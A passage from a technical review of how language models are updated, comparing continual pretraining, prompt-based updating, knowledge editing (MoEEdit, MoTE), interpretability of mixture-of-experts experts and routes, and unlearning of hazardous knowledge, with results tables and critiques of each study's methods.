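The last row shows that training models of different sizes on the same number of new tokens can easily make the larger ones seem to forget less. After 40 million tokens of Korean, loss on old text had risen by 0.66 in the 410-million-parameter model and by 0.10 in the 12-billion-parameter one, but the larger model had received only 1/29 as many new tokens per parameter. In a longer run, the larger model's loss on old text had risen by 0.04 after 40 million tokens and by 0.08 after 160 million.

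Larger models therefore probably forget somewhat less when the extra parameters leave them with spare capacity. But in all these experiments, the training method mattered at least as much as size, and none tested a dense model with close to a trillion parameters.

### Eleven years of monthly updates

A deployed model needs repeated updates. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, simulated this with 114 collections of web pages dating from May 2013 to July 2024. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first collection, then updated it once for each later collection, using about 2.9 billion tokens each time. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one for roughly every two years of the period.

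The table gives each method's average loss minus the loss of a single model trained on all the collections at once. Lower is better, and a difference of 0.08 means the model was about 8% more uncertain about the next token.

| Method | Total tokens | Earlier months | Current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| New data only, peak learning rate falls over the years | 440 billion | 0.058 | −0.002 |
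| Penalty on changing important weights | 440 billion | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Penalty on changed predictions | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Half new data, half old | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half new, half old, peak learning rate falls | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| New model every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Replay with a falling learning rate did as well as repeated retraining when tested on old pages and better on current ones, and it used 2.6 times less computation. The saving depends on needing an up-to-date model throughout the period. A developer who wanted only the 2024 model could train it once on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the monthly updates used.

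The penalty on changed predictions did not affect these scores, perhaps because it was too weak. The penalty usually compares predictions on the new text, but Marek and colleagues compared them on text resembling the old text.

Larger size reduced forgetting only a little. In shorter training runs on new data alone, the loss on earlier months was 0.079 above the reference for a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.072 for the 3-billion-parameter one. With half the data replayed, the gaps fell to 0.028 and 0.024.

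Replay can also keep a model out of date. It worsened predictions of the documentation for PyTorch, a software library from 2016, because many of the replayed pages were older than the library. It improved predictions of answers about mathematics and of the documentation for NumPy, an older library. On 22 general tests, the best updated model scored 50.1%, and the latest model trained from scratch scored 50.6%.

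### Changing the weights or the instructions

Some updates may not require changing the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a model, mostly on Qwen3-8B. Two of these, GEPA and ACE, leave the weights unchanged. GEPA rewrites the instructions in the prompt, and ACE keeps a written playbook of advice. The others include supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and methods that compress long texts.

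Changing the weights worked better when the tasks were of new kinds. The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. The best method was a form of fine-tuning in which the model from the previous stage acts as a teacher for the next. After the final stage, its scores on all three tasks were at or above their starting levels.

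Facts that had changed between successive monthly copies of Wikipedia were difficult for every method. GEPA learned the most, but scored only 0.24 out of 1 on these facts, and its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The fine-tuning method that had done best on new tasks fell from 0.30 to 0.15 on unchanged facts. Reinforcement learning gained up to 6.2 points on changed facts without lowering its score on unchanged ones.

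Written advice worked better when the kind of task stayed the same and the model had to learn from experience. In a simulated Gmail account, where each action depends on the result of the previous one, ACE raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-parameter model from zero to 40%. The models differ in size, so these results don't show which approach is better.

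The paper concludes that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of these settings. This conclusion doesn't cover looking up facts in a store, because none of the eight methods did that. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, such lookup beat weight editing.

### Teaching a model about new events

In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026), Zheng, Shao and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Zhejiang University compared training a model on facts with putting them in the prompt. Real news soon enters the training data of newer models, which makes it unreliable as a test, so the team invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, including typhoons, elections and a football World Cup. People checked the events for contradictions.

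The training method, Synapse, uses GPT-4.1 to write 6 to 15 news articles about each event. The smaller model first trains on these articles by predicting the next token. It then trains on questions, each paired with a better and a worse answer. The worse answer may be outdated, invented or an unnecessary refusal. But 40% of the answer pairs concern things the model can't know, and for these the better answer is to admit that. To teach 542 facts, Synapse used about 28,000 answer pairs, or 52 per fact, and an equal number of general examples to limit forgetting.

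| Model | Facts in the prompt, average of two methods | Synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 73.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.7% | 79.1% |

Synapse's advantage came from questions that require several facts or ask about an event's consequences. Models given the facts in their prompts often declined to answer questions about consequences, which Synapse trains models to answer. Putting the facts in the prompt worked better for questions about single facts, with 90.9% accuracy. Synapse had particular trouble with exact numbers such as wind speeds, but adding ten retrieved facts to the prompt fixed this, so the two approaches work best together.

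The general examples did much the same job as replay, although they were not the models' original training data. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test | Before training | New events only | With general examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 44.5% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| Less common facts (PopQA) | 33.0% | 26.8% | 31.1% |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 22.8% | 14.0% | 24.8% |

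Replacing facts a model already holds is harder than adding new ones. Zheng and colleagues also used Synapse to make 100 false changes to existing facts. After training on those changes alone, the model answered only 10% of questions about unchanged facts correctly. Adding generated questions about unchanged facts to the training data raised this to 52%, and the model learned the changes slightly better.

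## Are the experts in mixture-of-experts models separate, understandable parts?

Editing and further training both do damage because old and new behaviour depend on the same parameters. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models already keep most of their parameters in separate experts. If each expert did one job that a person could name, and the rest of the network still worked without it, developers could inspect, repair or delete experts one at a time. Researchers have some evidence that people can describe what experts do, but very little that experts can be removed without harming the rest of the network.

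### Why routing might reduce superposition

In a dense layer, a neuron reserved for a feature that appears once in 10,000 tokens would waste computation on almost every token, so training packs several rare features into the same neurons. An expert for rare features uses computation only when the router selects it. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, argue that this removes much of the pressure towards this packing, called superposition, and that a feature competes for space only with other features in the same expert.

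The earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows how this could work. Suppose a layer has three experts with two dimensions each, one for features A and B, one for A and C, and one for B and C. If the router always picks the right expert, no features need to overlap unless all three are active at once. But the layer has six dimensions instead of two, and the number of experts grows quickly with the number of features. Covering every combination of five features out of 100 would take about 75 million experts. Real models have far fewer, so some features have to overlap within an expert or be left out.

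Chaudhari and colleagues trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. One network was dense, and the others divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and networks with more experts stored fewer. The dense network also reconstructed its input more accurately than any of the MoE networks, although the gap narrowed with more experts. The MoE networks had less superposition partly because they stored fewer features.

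The experiment provides little evidence about sparser routing, because all three MoE networks ran 20 to 25% of their experts. It also measured overlap between features, and a feature that overlaps with no other can still be spread over several neurons. In another test, Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 small networks from ordinary random starting values. Of their 1,000 experts, 461 did not represent a single feature without overlap.

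### Neurons inside experts

In a 2026 ICML paper, Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in real language models. They compared six MoE models with six dense ones on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX documents, 20 elements of computer code and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it. They trained k-sparse probes, which can use only k neurons, on every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoE models. For each concept they reported the best probe's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the probe finds most of the examples and raises few false alarms.

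The experts did better in all four categories, and the gap was largest at k = 1. A single neuron in an expert was often enough for a nearly perfect score, while dense models usually needed more. OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them per token, beat the dense OLMo-7B, so a larger total parameter count can't explain the result. Scores also rose as routing became sparser, from Mixtral-8x7B to Qwen3-30B-A3B. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing pushes each neuron towards a single meaning.

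The method gave the MoE models two advantages, however. Each expert's probe received only tokens that the router had sent to that expert, while the dense probes received all 5,000. Herbst and colleagues did this to measure what an expert represents when it runs. But the router may already have done part of the classification. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert are verbs, a probe that labels every token a verb has an F1 of 0.97. The same probe would score 0.67 on a balanced sample. The paper describes no rebalancing after this filter, and choosing the best expert for each concept favours experts with unbalanced samples.

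The other advantage is the number of probes. Each dense model had between 16 and 36 layers from which to choose the best, and the MoE models had hundreds or thousands of experts:

| Model | Active experts per layer | Routing sparsity | Experts to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 0.13 | 768 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 0.13 | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 6 of 66 | 0.09 | about 1,800 |
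| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4 of 65 | 0.06 | about 3,000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.06 | 6,144 |

The models with sparser routing also had more experts, so the trend could come from either.

Choosing the best of many probes can raise the score a lot through luck alone. Suppose every probe has a true accuracy of 80%. Herbst and colleagues kept a quarter of the tokens for testing, or 1,250 for a dense layer, so the best of 36 such probes would score about 82%. If the router spread the tokens evenly, each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would have only about 78 test tokens, and the best of 6,144 probes would score about 95%. These estimates are rough, because real probes are not all equally good and their errors are not independent.

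The paper's appendices contain no control for the filter or the number of probes. A fairer test would divide each dense layer into many small blocks of neurons and filter the tokens for each block similarly. The dense models may also be clearer than the probes suggest, since Cammarata's audit found one main function for most neuron poles in the dense Qwen3-32B. Experts may still have clearer neurons than dense layers, but the size of the difference is unknown. Herbst and colleagues lacked the computer memory to test the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, though they expect the result to hold for them.

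### Labels for whole experts

Even if every neuron in an expert had one meaning, the expert as a whole might do hundreds of unrelated things. Herbst and colleagues therefore labelled nearly 1,100 whole experts in OLMoE, ERNIE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They first looked for the passages in which each expert had the most influence, measured by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream:

gᵢ(x) ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

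An explainer model used 20 of these passages, and the words the expert promoted in them, to label the expert. A scorer then used the label to distinguish ten more of the expert's passages from ten that belonged to other experts in the same layer. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and the average for Qwen3-30B-A3B was often above 0.9.

These labels describe what an expert does when it is most active. The average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would process about 125,000 of the 2 million tokens in the sample, but its label and score depend on at most 40 passages. Expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX, and its label has a perfect score. Yet the mix of tokens that the router sends to this expert hardly differs from the layer's average, scoring between 0.01 and 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no tokens in common. The expert probably also processes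 a lot of ordinary text that its label doesn't cover.

Herbst and colleagues tested whether the labels predict an expert's effect. Using only the labels, they generated 20 prompts for each of 30 OLMoE experts. Each prompt has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. They ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much their outputs directly raised the target word's score. In most cases, the expert the prompt was written for ranked first or elsewhere in the top eight.

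An expert can easily rank in the top eight, because only eight experts run for each token and the other 56 contribute nothing. Any expert that runs and raises the target's score at all will be among the eight. On prompts written for other experts, the labelled expert did not run in 80% of cases, but an expert picked at random would not run in 87.5% of cases. The contrast between the two sets of prompts shows that labels help predict when an expert will run, but not that the model needs the expert, because Herbst and colleagues calculated each expert's contribution without removing any experts.

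### Domains, words or narrow tasks

Researchers have long disagreed about what experts specialise in. The OLMoE and DeepSeek teams, among others, reported experts for broad domains such as biology or code. Researchers studying Mixtral and OpenMoE, an early open model, found that routing depends mostly on the word or its grammar. Herbst and colleagues think that both views are incomplete and that experts do narrow tasks. Their examples include an expert for place names in Iranian administrative districts and another for the rules of role-playing games.

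They support this with a measure of how unusual an expert's output is. They sort the vocabulary into clusters and compare P, the share of each cluster among the words that the expert promotes, with Q, the average for the layer:

S = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the LaTeX expert, S is 0.05 with ten broad clusters and 0.35 with 5,000 narrow ones. Many experts in late layers show the same pattern, which Herbst and colleagues take as evidence that these experts do narrow tasks. But merging clusters can never raise S, so narrow clusters tend to give higher scores for any expert, including one that covers a whole domain. The low score with ten clusters is better evidence, because an expert for a broad domain should already score high with those clusters.

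Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to avoid choosing the categories themselves. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) describes an SAE trained on the output of an MoE layer, which lets researchers calculate how much each expert contributes to each feature. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert mainly supplies features for Java and another supplies features for web pages. These specialties are narrower than "code" but much broader than closing a bracket, so experts may vary in how broad their specialties are.

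Better models do not necessarily have more specialised experts. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, also from ICML 2026, introduces the Semantic Specialization Index, which measures specialisation from SAE features. The index did not rise steadily during training or keep increasing as models improved. Both studies depend on SAE dictionaries, which can change considerably with the random values used to start SAE training.

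#### Why routing is hard to interpret

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain specialisation by the router's simplicity. If P is the matrix that turns a token's vector h into the experts' scores, then for any two tokens

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch a vector. Tokens with similar vectors therefore have similar scores and usually go to the same experts. Texts from one domain share experts because their vectors are similar, and to explain the routing, researchers have to explain the vectors. That is the same problem they face in a dense model. It may be harder in an MoE model, because tokens with very different vectors can also go to the same expert.

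One study took 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, ran them through three MoE models, and compared which experts were used most. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of these experts, about as much as one model's solutions to different problems. The way a solution is written therefore affected routing about as much as the problem itself. All the texts were mathematics, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of subject matter.

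Routing can also change once a model starts to write. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model was reading them, but the patterns diverged as it answered the question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then kept only the 12 busiest of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers. This raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but did much more harm on the model's answers. An expert that seems unnecessary when the model reads may therefore matter when it writes. They did not see the same damage in a model that doesn't write out its reasoning, so the effect may not be general.

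### Experts that work in every domain

Some experts seem to have no specialty. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU's exam questions, which they sorted into nine domains. For each layer, they looked for experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of the domains, and called the ones with the highest and steadiest ranks the "standing committee."

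The committees had between one and five members. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight, not counting two experts that always run. In one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, five of 128 received 67%. In other layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the committee was a single expert that received about 14% of the weight. Committee members tended to handle question words, question marks and common words such as "the", while technical terms went to other experts, which varied.

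Wang, Xu and colleagues measured the routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, which may partly explain the overlap between domains. They repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web pages in ten languages and again found small committees, which received 12 to 66% of the routing weight. But the members were mostly different for this kind of text. Of the 28 committee members they list for web pages, only eight were on the same layer's committee for exam questions.

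When Wang, Xu and colleagues blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer. The share of wrong answers barely changed, because the model mostly gave no answer where it had previously been correct. Blocking the committee may therefore have damaged the model's ability to reply in the required form more than its knowledge of the subjects. The researchers did not block the same number of other experts for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that committee members matter more than the rest.

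### Meaning in the route

Even if single experts have many uses, the sequence of experts a token passes through may be more specific. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, recording the top-scoring expert in each layer. Colons in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times took visibly different routes.

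Their explanation starts from what a router can read. A vector in this model has 2,048 entries, but the router has only 128 rows, one per expert, so it responds to at most 128 directions. Ye and colleagues split each vector into two parts:

h = h_visible + h_blind, with P h_blind = 0

The blind part can't affect the choice of experts in that layer. In the six models studied, it held most of the information about the language, the exact word and its position in the text. The visible part changed a lot from one layer to the next, so each router sorted tokens differently. One router's choice sorts tokens only coarsely, but the choices across several layers can together pick out a narrow group.

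To test this, Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through gpt-oss-20b and grouped the tokens that had the same top expert in each of nine middle layers. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat). The researchers also clustered the visible and blind parts of the vectors separately. For each part, at least 95% of the clusters were interpretable. But clusters based on the blind part mostly repeated a single word. Ten tokens from one of these clusters included 1.1 different tokens on average, compared with 4.3 for the visible part.

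This is good evidence that routes reflect meaning, but weaker evidence that the routes are parts of the network. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible routes. Two tokens that take the same route probably have similar vectors in every layer, so they likely have something in common. Ye and colleagues also followed only the top expert in each layer, although gpt-oss-20b runs four.

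In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), researchers at the chip company AMD, tested whether routes affect what a model writes. They raised the router's scores for chosen experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B without editing the vectors. When they pushed a colon from a type annotation onto the route for clock times, the share of digits in the text that followed rose from 9% to 79%, while a random route gave 2%. A route built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random route did, but their total probability was still below 1% and the text hardly changed. They suggest that formats persist because each digit makes another digit more likely, while a religious word has no such effect.

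The intervention gave the forced experts about 96% of the weight in their layer, far more than the roughly 42% a top expert usually supplies. At a weight of 42%, the religion experts still made religious words about 3.5 times as likely as in the unmodified model. The method raised the likelihood of religious words much less in OLMoE than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and not at all in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. So the choice of experts can influence the output in at least one model, but this doesn't show that the model depends on those experts under normal routing.

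### Removing an expert

Athmaram and colleagues also ran the test that Herbst and colleagues left out. In prompts with a missing word, they removed one expert that the model had chosen from the topic's route, and compared the effect with that of removing another expert. For religion, the probability of the right kind of word fell by 0.26 percentage points more than in the comparison, with a 95% interval from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less. When the comparison expert had an output of similar size, the difference shrank to 0.09 points. Neither result is clearly different from zero. A similar test with clock times was uninformative because the model already gave the answer a probability of 99.98%.

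A single expert can have more effect in a network designed to make experts individually controllable. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained a model of about 80 million parameters with 8,192 tiny experts, each equivalent to one neuron. Blocking one expert for words about time cut the probability of such words by 34%, and blocking one for places cut the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose them for the test prompts. They judged only 15% of the experts to have one clear meaning and 65% to be moderately polysemantic.

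An expert with an accurate label is therefore not necessarily a module. Suppose a developer deletes the LaTeX expert from OLMoE. The model might still close its brackets, because seven other experts run in the same layer and other layers may promote the same symbols. Every ordinary token that the router used to send to this expert would also get a different output. If the expert were in an earlier layer, deleting it could also cause routing shift. The developer couldn't tell from the label how large any of these effects would be.

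Deleting a whole route would be even less precise, because its experts also belong to many other routes. If gpt-oss-20b used its experts evenly and independently, about a quarter of all tokens would lose their top expert in at least one layer when the nine experts on one route were removed. Athmaram and colleagues leave the removal of whole routes to future work.

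## Is a mixture-of-experts model easier to edit and update?

Suppose that Qwen3-30B-A3B stored the name of a country's president in one expert. A developer could change the name there and leave the layer's other 127 experts alone. In a dense layer, every token passes through the edited matrix, but a router that uses its experts evenly sends only one token in 16 to each expert, so most tokens would bypass the edited one. However, eight experts process each token together, and every later layer depends on their combined output. Gu and colleagues, who developed the MoEEdit editor, describe three resulting obstacles, which are the computation an edit requires, the blending of the experts' outputs, and changes in how later layers route tokens.

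### Three obstacles

Editing a mixture-of-experts model takes more computation because each expert is a separate key-value memory. To find the best change to all the experts in a layer at once, an editing method has to invert a matrix with a row for every neuron in every expert. A layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts with 768 neurons each, so the matrix has 98,304 rows and takes up 39 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Inversion time grows with the cube of the number of rows, so this would take about 320 times as long as for a layer of Llama 3 8B.

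Editing a single expert takes less compute, but the layer's output is a weighted sum of that expert's output and seven others. If the router gives the expert a weight of 0.1, the expert's output has to change by 10 units to change the layer's output by 1. The same edit would change the layer's output by 5 for another token that activates the same neurons but for which the router gives the expert a weight of 0.5.

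Routing shift is harder to foresee. A later layer's router might send each token to the expert with the higher score, where expert A's score is the first entry of the incoming vector and expert B's is the second. For the vector (1.0, 0.9, 0.3), the router picks A. If an edit in an earlier layer adds (−0.05, 0.10, 0) to that vector, the scores become 0.95 and 1.00, and the router picks B. If A's output is (2, 0, 0) and B's is (0, 0, 2), the layer's output changes about 25 times as much as its input. A larger edit that added 0.5 to the third entry would not have changed the choice, because neither score depends on that entry.

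The example exaggerates the danger. When a router picks eight experts, a small change usually replaces the lowest-ranked one, which has little weight. These replacements become a problem when they add up over dozens of layers.

Gu and colleagues measure the effect by routing similarity, the overlap between the sets of experts chosen before and after an edit:

routing similarity = experts in both sets / experts in either set

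If seven of eight experts stay the same, the two sets share seven experts out of nine distinct ones, so the similarity is 7/9, or 0.78. If six stay the same, it is 6/10.

### How MoEEdit keeps routes stable

Like AlphaEdit, MoEEdit changes only the directions that old keys hardly use, but it does this separately for each expert. It runs sample text through the model, collects the keys in expert n, and builds a projection Pₙ that removes the directions those keys use. A change projected through Pₙ barely affects the expert's output on the sample text, so later routers receive nearly the same vectors and select nearly the same experts.

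To avoid the huge matrix, MoEEdit solves for one expert at a time:

Δₙ = (Σ gᵢ rᵢ kᵢᵀ) (Σ gᵢ² kᵢkᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Pₙ

The sums run over the edits in a batch. For edit i, kᵢ is the projected key in expert n, gᵢ is the expert's routing weight, and rᵢ is the gap that remains between the layer's output and the target after the other experts' changes. λ limits the size of the change. The matrix to invert now has only 768 rows. MoEEdit then moves to the next expert, and cycles through the active experts several times (four for Qwen3-30B-A3B). Repeated rounds approach the problem's single best solution.

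Gu and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B in batches of 50, and compared MoEEdit with four methods designed for dense models. The last column gives the average routing similarity in layers 11 to 40 for facts that nobody edited:

| Method | New answer | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged | Routing similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 13.3% | 15.1% | 84.5% | 1 |
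| Fine-tuning | 80.7% | 64.0% | 41.4% | 0.28 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each change | 82.4% | 22.8% | 71.5% | 0.51 |
| AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA | 51.9% | 49.8% | 48.1% | 0.22 |
| UnKE, an editor for longer texts | 89.3% | 82.9% | 48.2% | 0.45 |
| MoEEdit | 99.3% | 94.1% | 81.0% | 0.89 |

Without the projection, MoEEdit's routing similarity fell to 0.73, still well above the other methods' scores, so the projection explains only part of its lead. Gu and colleagues did not report how accurate the edits were without the projection.

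On gpt-oss-20b, MoEEdit produced the new answer on 95.9% of prompts but only 44.1% of paraphrases, compared with 58.4% of paraphrases for plain fine-tuning. On zsRE, it scored 84.5% for Qwen and 81.7% for gpt-oss, and no other method exceeded 47% on either model.

These tests are lenient. The unedited Qwen model already scored 41.3% on the new zsRE answers, much as Llama 3 8B did under teacher forcing, so the real success rate in free generation is probably lower. A thousand edits in 20 batches is also a short sequence compared with those used to test dense models. The same test was not run on a dense model of similar quality, so the results show that editing an MoE model can work, but not whether it works better or worse than editing a dense one.

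### A faster editor that disturbs more routes

The amount of computation turned out to be the easiest obstacle to remove. Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* that a batch of 50 edits involves only 50 combined keys. A standard identity then lets the editor invert a 50-row matrix instead of one with 98,304 rows and get the same answer.

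Their editor, MoTE, also saves time by solving only for the last of the edited layers and passing scaled-down versions of the solution to the earlier ones. Used alone, these two shortcuts reduced success on paraphrases to 69.7%, compared with 86.5% for MoEEdit. MoTE raised this to 82.6% by treating the experts' weight matrices as one three-dimensional block and allowing only changes built from the main patterns in that block. Excluding the time needed to compute the target values, MoTE made 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B in 77 seconds, while MoEEdit took 477.

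MoTE disturbs more routes, with a routing similarity of 0.60 to 0.74 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, depending on the layers and the facts. It still produced the new answer on 97.0% of prompts and left answers about similar subjects unchanged 79.6% of the time. An edit can therefore change one or two of the eight experts used at each layer and still do well on these tests. This weakens the case for treating routing similarity as a goal in itself, though neither team checked whether the edited models could still reason or write code.

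Small differences between the two papers' results mean little. When Maksimov and colleagues reran MoEEdit, it scored 86.5% on paraphrases instead of 94.1%, perhaps because they used a later release of the Qwen model.

### Forgetting in MoE and dense models

As with editing, the hope is that further training on new material will change only a few experts. The two most careful comparisons match the models in different ways.

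In *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025) compared dense and MoE models matched on computation per token. They trained a dense model of 570 million parameters and four MoE models with about 500 million active parameters and 2 billion in total. Each model saw 400 billion tokens of English and then 200 billion of German or code, with 30 to 40% of the second stage replayed from the first. They compared the dense model and the best MoE design with versions trained from scratch on everything, which took three times as many tokens as the update. On English tests, both models scored about 0.3 points lower after the German update than after full retraining. After the code update, the dense model scored 0.4 points lower and the MoE model 1.1. The MoE model scored higher throughout, but it had started out better and was no easier to update. Its busiest experts received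 about the same share of tokens as after full retraining, so updating did not leave any single chip with much more of the work, a problem that dense models don't have.

Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, instead compared two models matched on pretraining loss, a dense model with a billion parameters and an MoE model with 500 million active parameters. They trained each on half a billion tokens of books, mathematics, code or German. The models learned about equally well, but the dense one forgot 21% more on average, or 13% more when a quarter of the training data came from the original corpus. This is the best evidence that MoE models forget less, but it has two weaknesses. Chu and colleagues froze the MoE model's routers but trained every part of the dense model. The MoE model also stores eight times as many expert parameters as it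 uses per token, so spare capacity could explain the result without any separation between experts.

*Group then Scale* (2025) found a larger difference after adding four languages to models already trained on 18. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, rose by 2.0 on the less common of the original languages in a dense model and by 0.7 in an MoE model. But the MoE model had experts assigned to groups of languages and its own training method, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary MoE models.

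Routing doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, added small routed experts to a dense Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and trained it on eight tasks in turn. Scores on earlier tasks still fell by 11.2 points. They blame the router's input, a single vector that mixes information about subject, word frequency and position, so that many kinds of token end up on the same route. They count the kinds on a route as

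N = 1 / Σ p(c)²

where p(c) is the share of the route's tokens that are of kind c. Four equally common kinds give N = 4. Routes with a higher N forgot more. Giving each attention head's part of the vector its own router and experts cut the loss to 4.5 points. In an 8-billion-parameter model, though, it only cut the loss from 5.5 points to 5.1.

### Training selected parts

Developers can also choose which experts to train. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Expert Specialization*, tracked which experts the model used for each of six domains, directed each domain's training updates to those experts, and gradually froze the rest. They report 89% less forgetting than with full fine-tuning. That is a weak baseline, however, and a dense model might gain as much from training selected neurons.

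The router is an appealing part to edit because it is small. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one layer's router has 262,144 parameters, about 0.001% of the model. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the model's results on competition mathematics by training only the last layer's router. Attempts to remove knowledge show that changing the router can also do a lot of damage.

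### Removing knowledge

A developer may want to remove dangerous or copyrighted material from a model and keep everything else. The usual methods train the model to do badly on the unwanted material while a second loss protects its performance on other text. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested four such methods on two MoE models and two dense ones. The MoE models usually lost more of their general ability, but the four models also differed in size and training data.

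Training an MoE model to forget unwanted material can lower its score on that material by sending the tokens to other experts, which leaves the knowledge where it was and damages experts that never held it. When Zhuang and colleagues trained only the routers of Qwen1.5-MoE, accuracy on a four-option test of hazardous knowledge fell from 41.9% to 25.3%, about the level of guessing. The experts had not changed, so any hazardous knowledge they held was still in their weights. Accuracy on general knowledge also fell, from 59.8% to 29.8%, so retraining the routers had mostly broken the model.

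Freezing the routers seems the obvious answer, but it fails because of routing shift. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, removed knowledge of cyberattacks from Qwen3-30B-A3B and measured accuracy and routing similarity on material the model was supposed to keep:

| Treatment of the routers | Accuracy on removed material | Accuracy on retained material | Routing similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
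| Train freely | 26% | 35% | 0.43 |
| Freeze | 26% | 32% | 0.57 |
| Train, but preserve choices on retained text | 24% | 65% | 0.96 |
| Train freely, then refit to the old choices | 28% | 66% | 0.99 |

The last method corrects for the shift directly by adjusting each router until the new vectors produce the old scores. This adds about a fifth to the training time. The 70% retained accuracy that Zhu and colleagues cite for dense models comes from earlier work on other models.

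They also tested whether the knowledge was really gone by forcing the edited model to use its original experts. This raised accuracy on the removed material from 26% to 37% with ordinary training, but only from 24% to 27% with the method in the third row.

#### Is one expert enough?

Zhuang and colleagues' remedy comes closest to the original hope. They find the expert used most for the unwanted material, train only that expert and its part of the router, and add a penalty that keeps the router choosing it. This changes 0.06% of the parameters. On Qwen1.5-MoE, it lowered the hazardous-knowledge score to 25.4%. The general-knowledge score was 53.5%, compared with 35.6% when the same removal method trained the whole model.

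That doesn't show that the chosen expert held the knowledge. A randomly chosen expert worked much worse on Qwen1.5-MoE, leaving hazardous knowledge at 35.1%, but slightly better on DeepSeek-V2-Lite (27.2%, compared with 28.6% for the chosen expert). In the forcing test by Zhu and colleagues, accuracy under the one-expert method recovered from 25% to 33%, so other experts probably still held some of the material. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) also argues that one expert is too few, and reports a better balance from training several. Zhuang and colleagues had found that training six experts harmed general ability more than training one. Both findings can hold, because changing only one expert does the least damage to general ability but leaves the most hazardous knowledge in the model.

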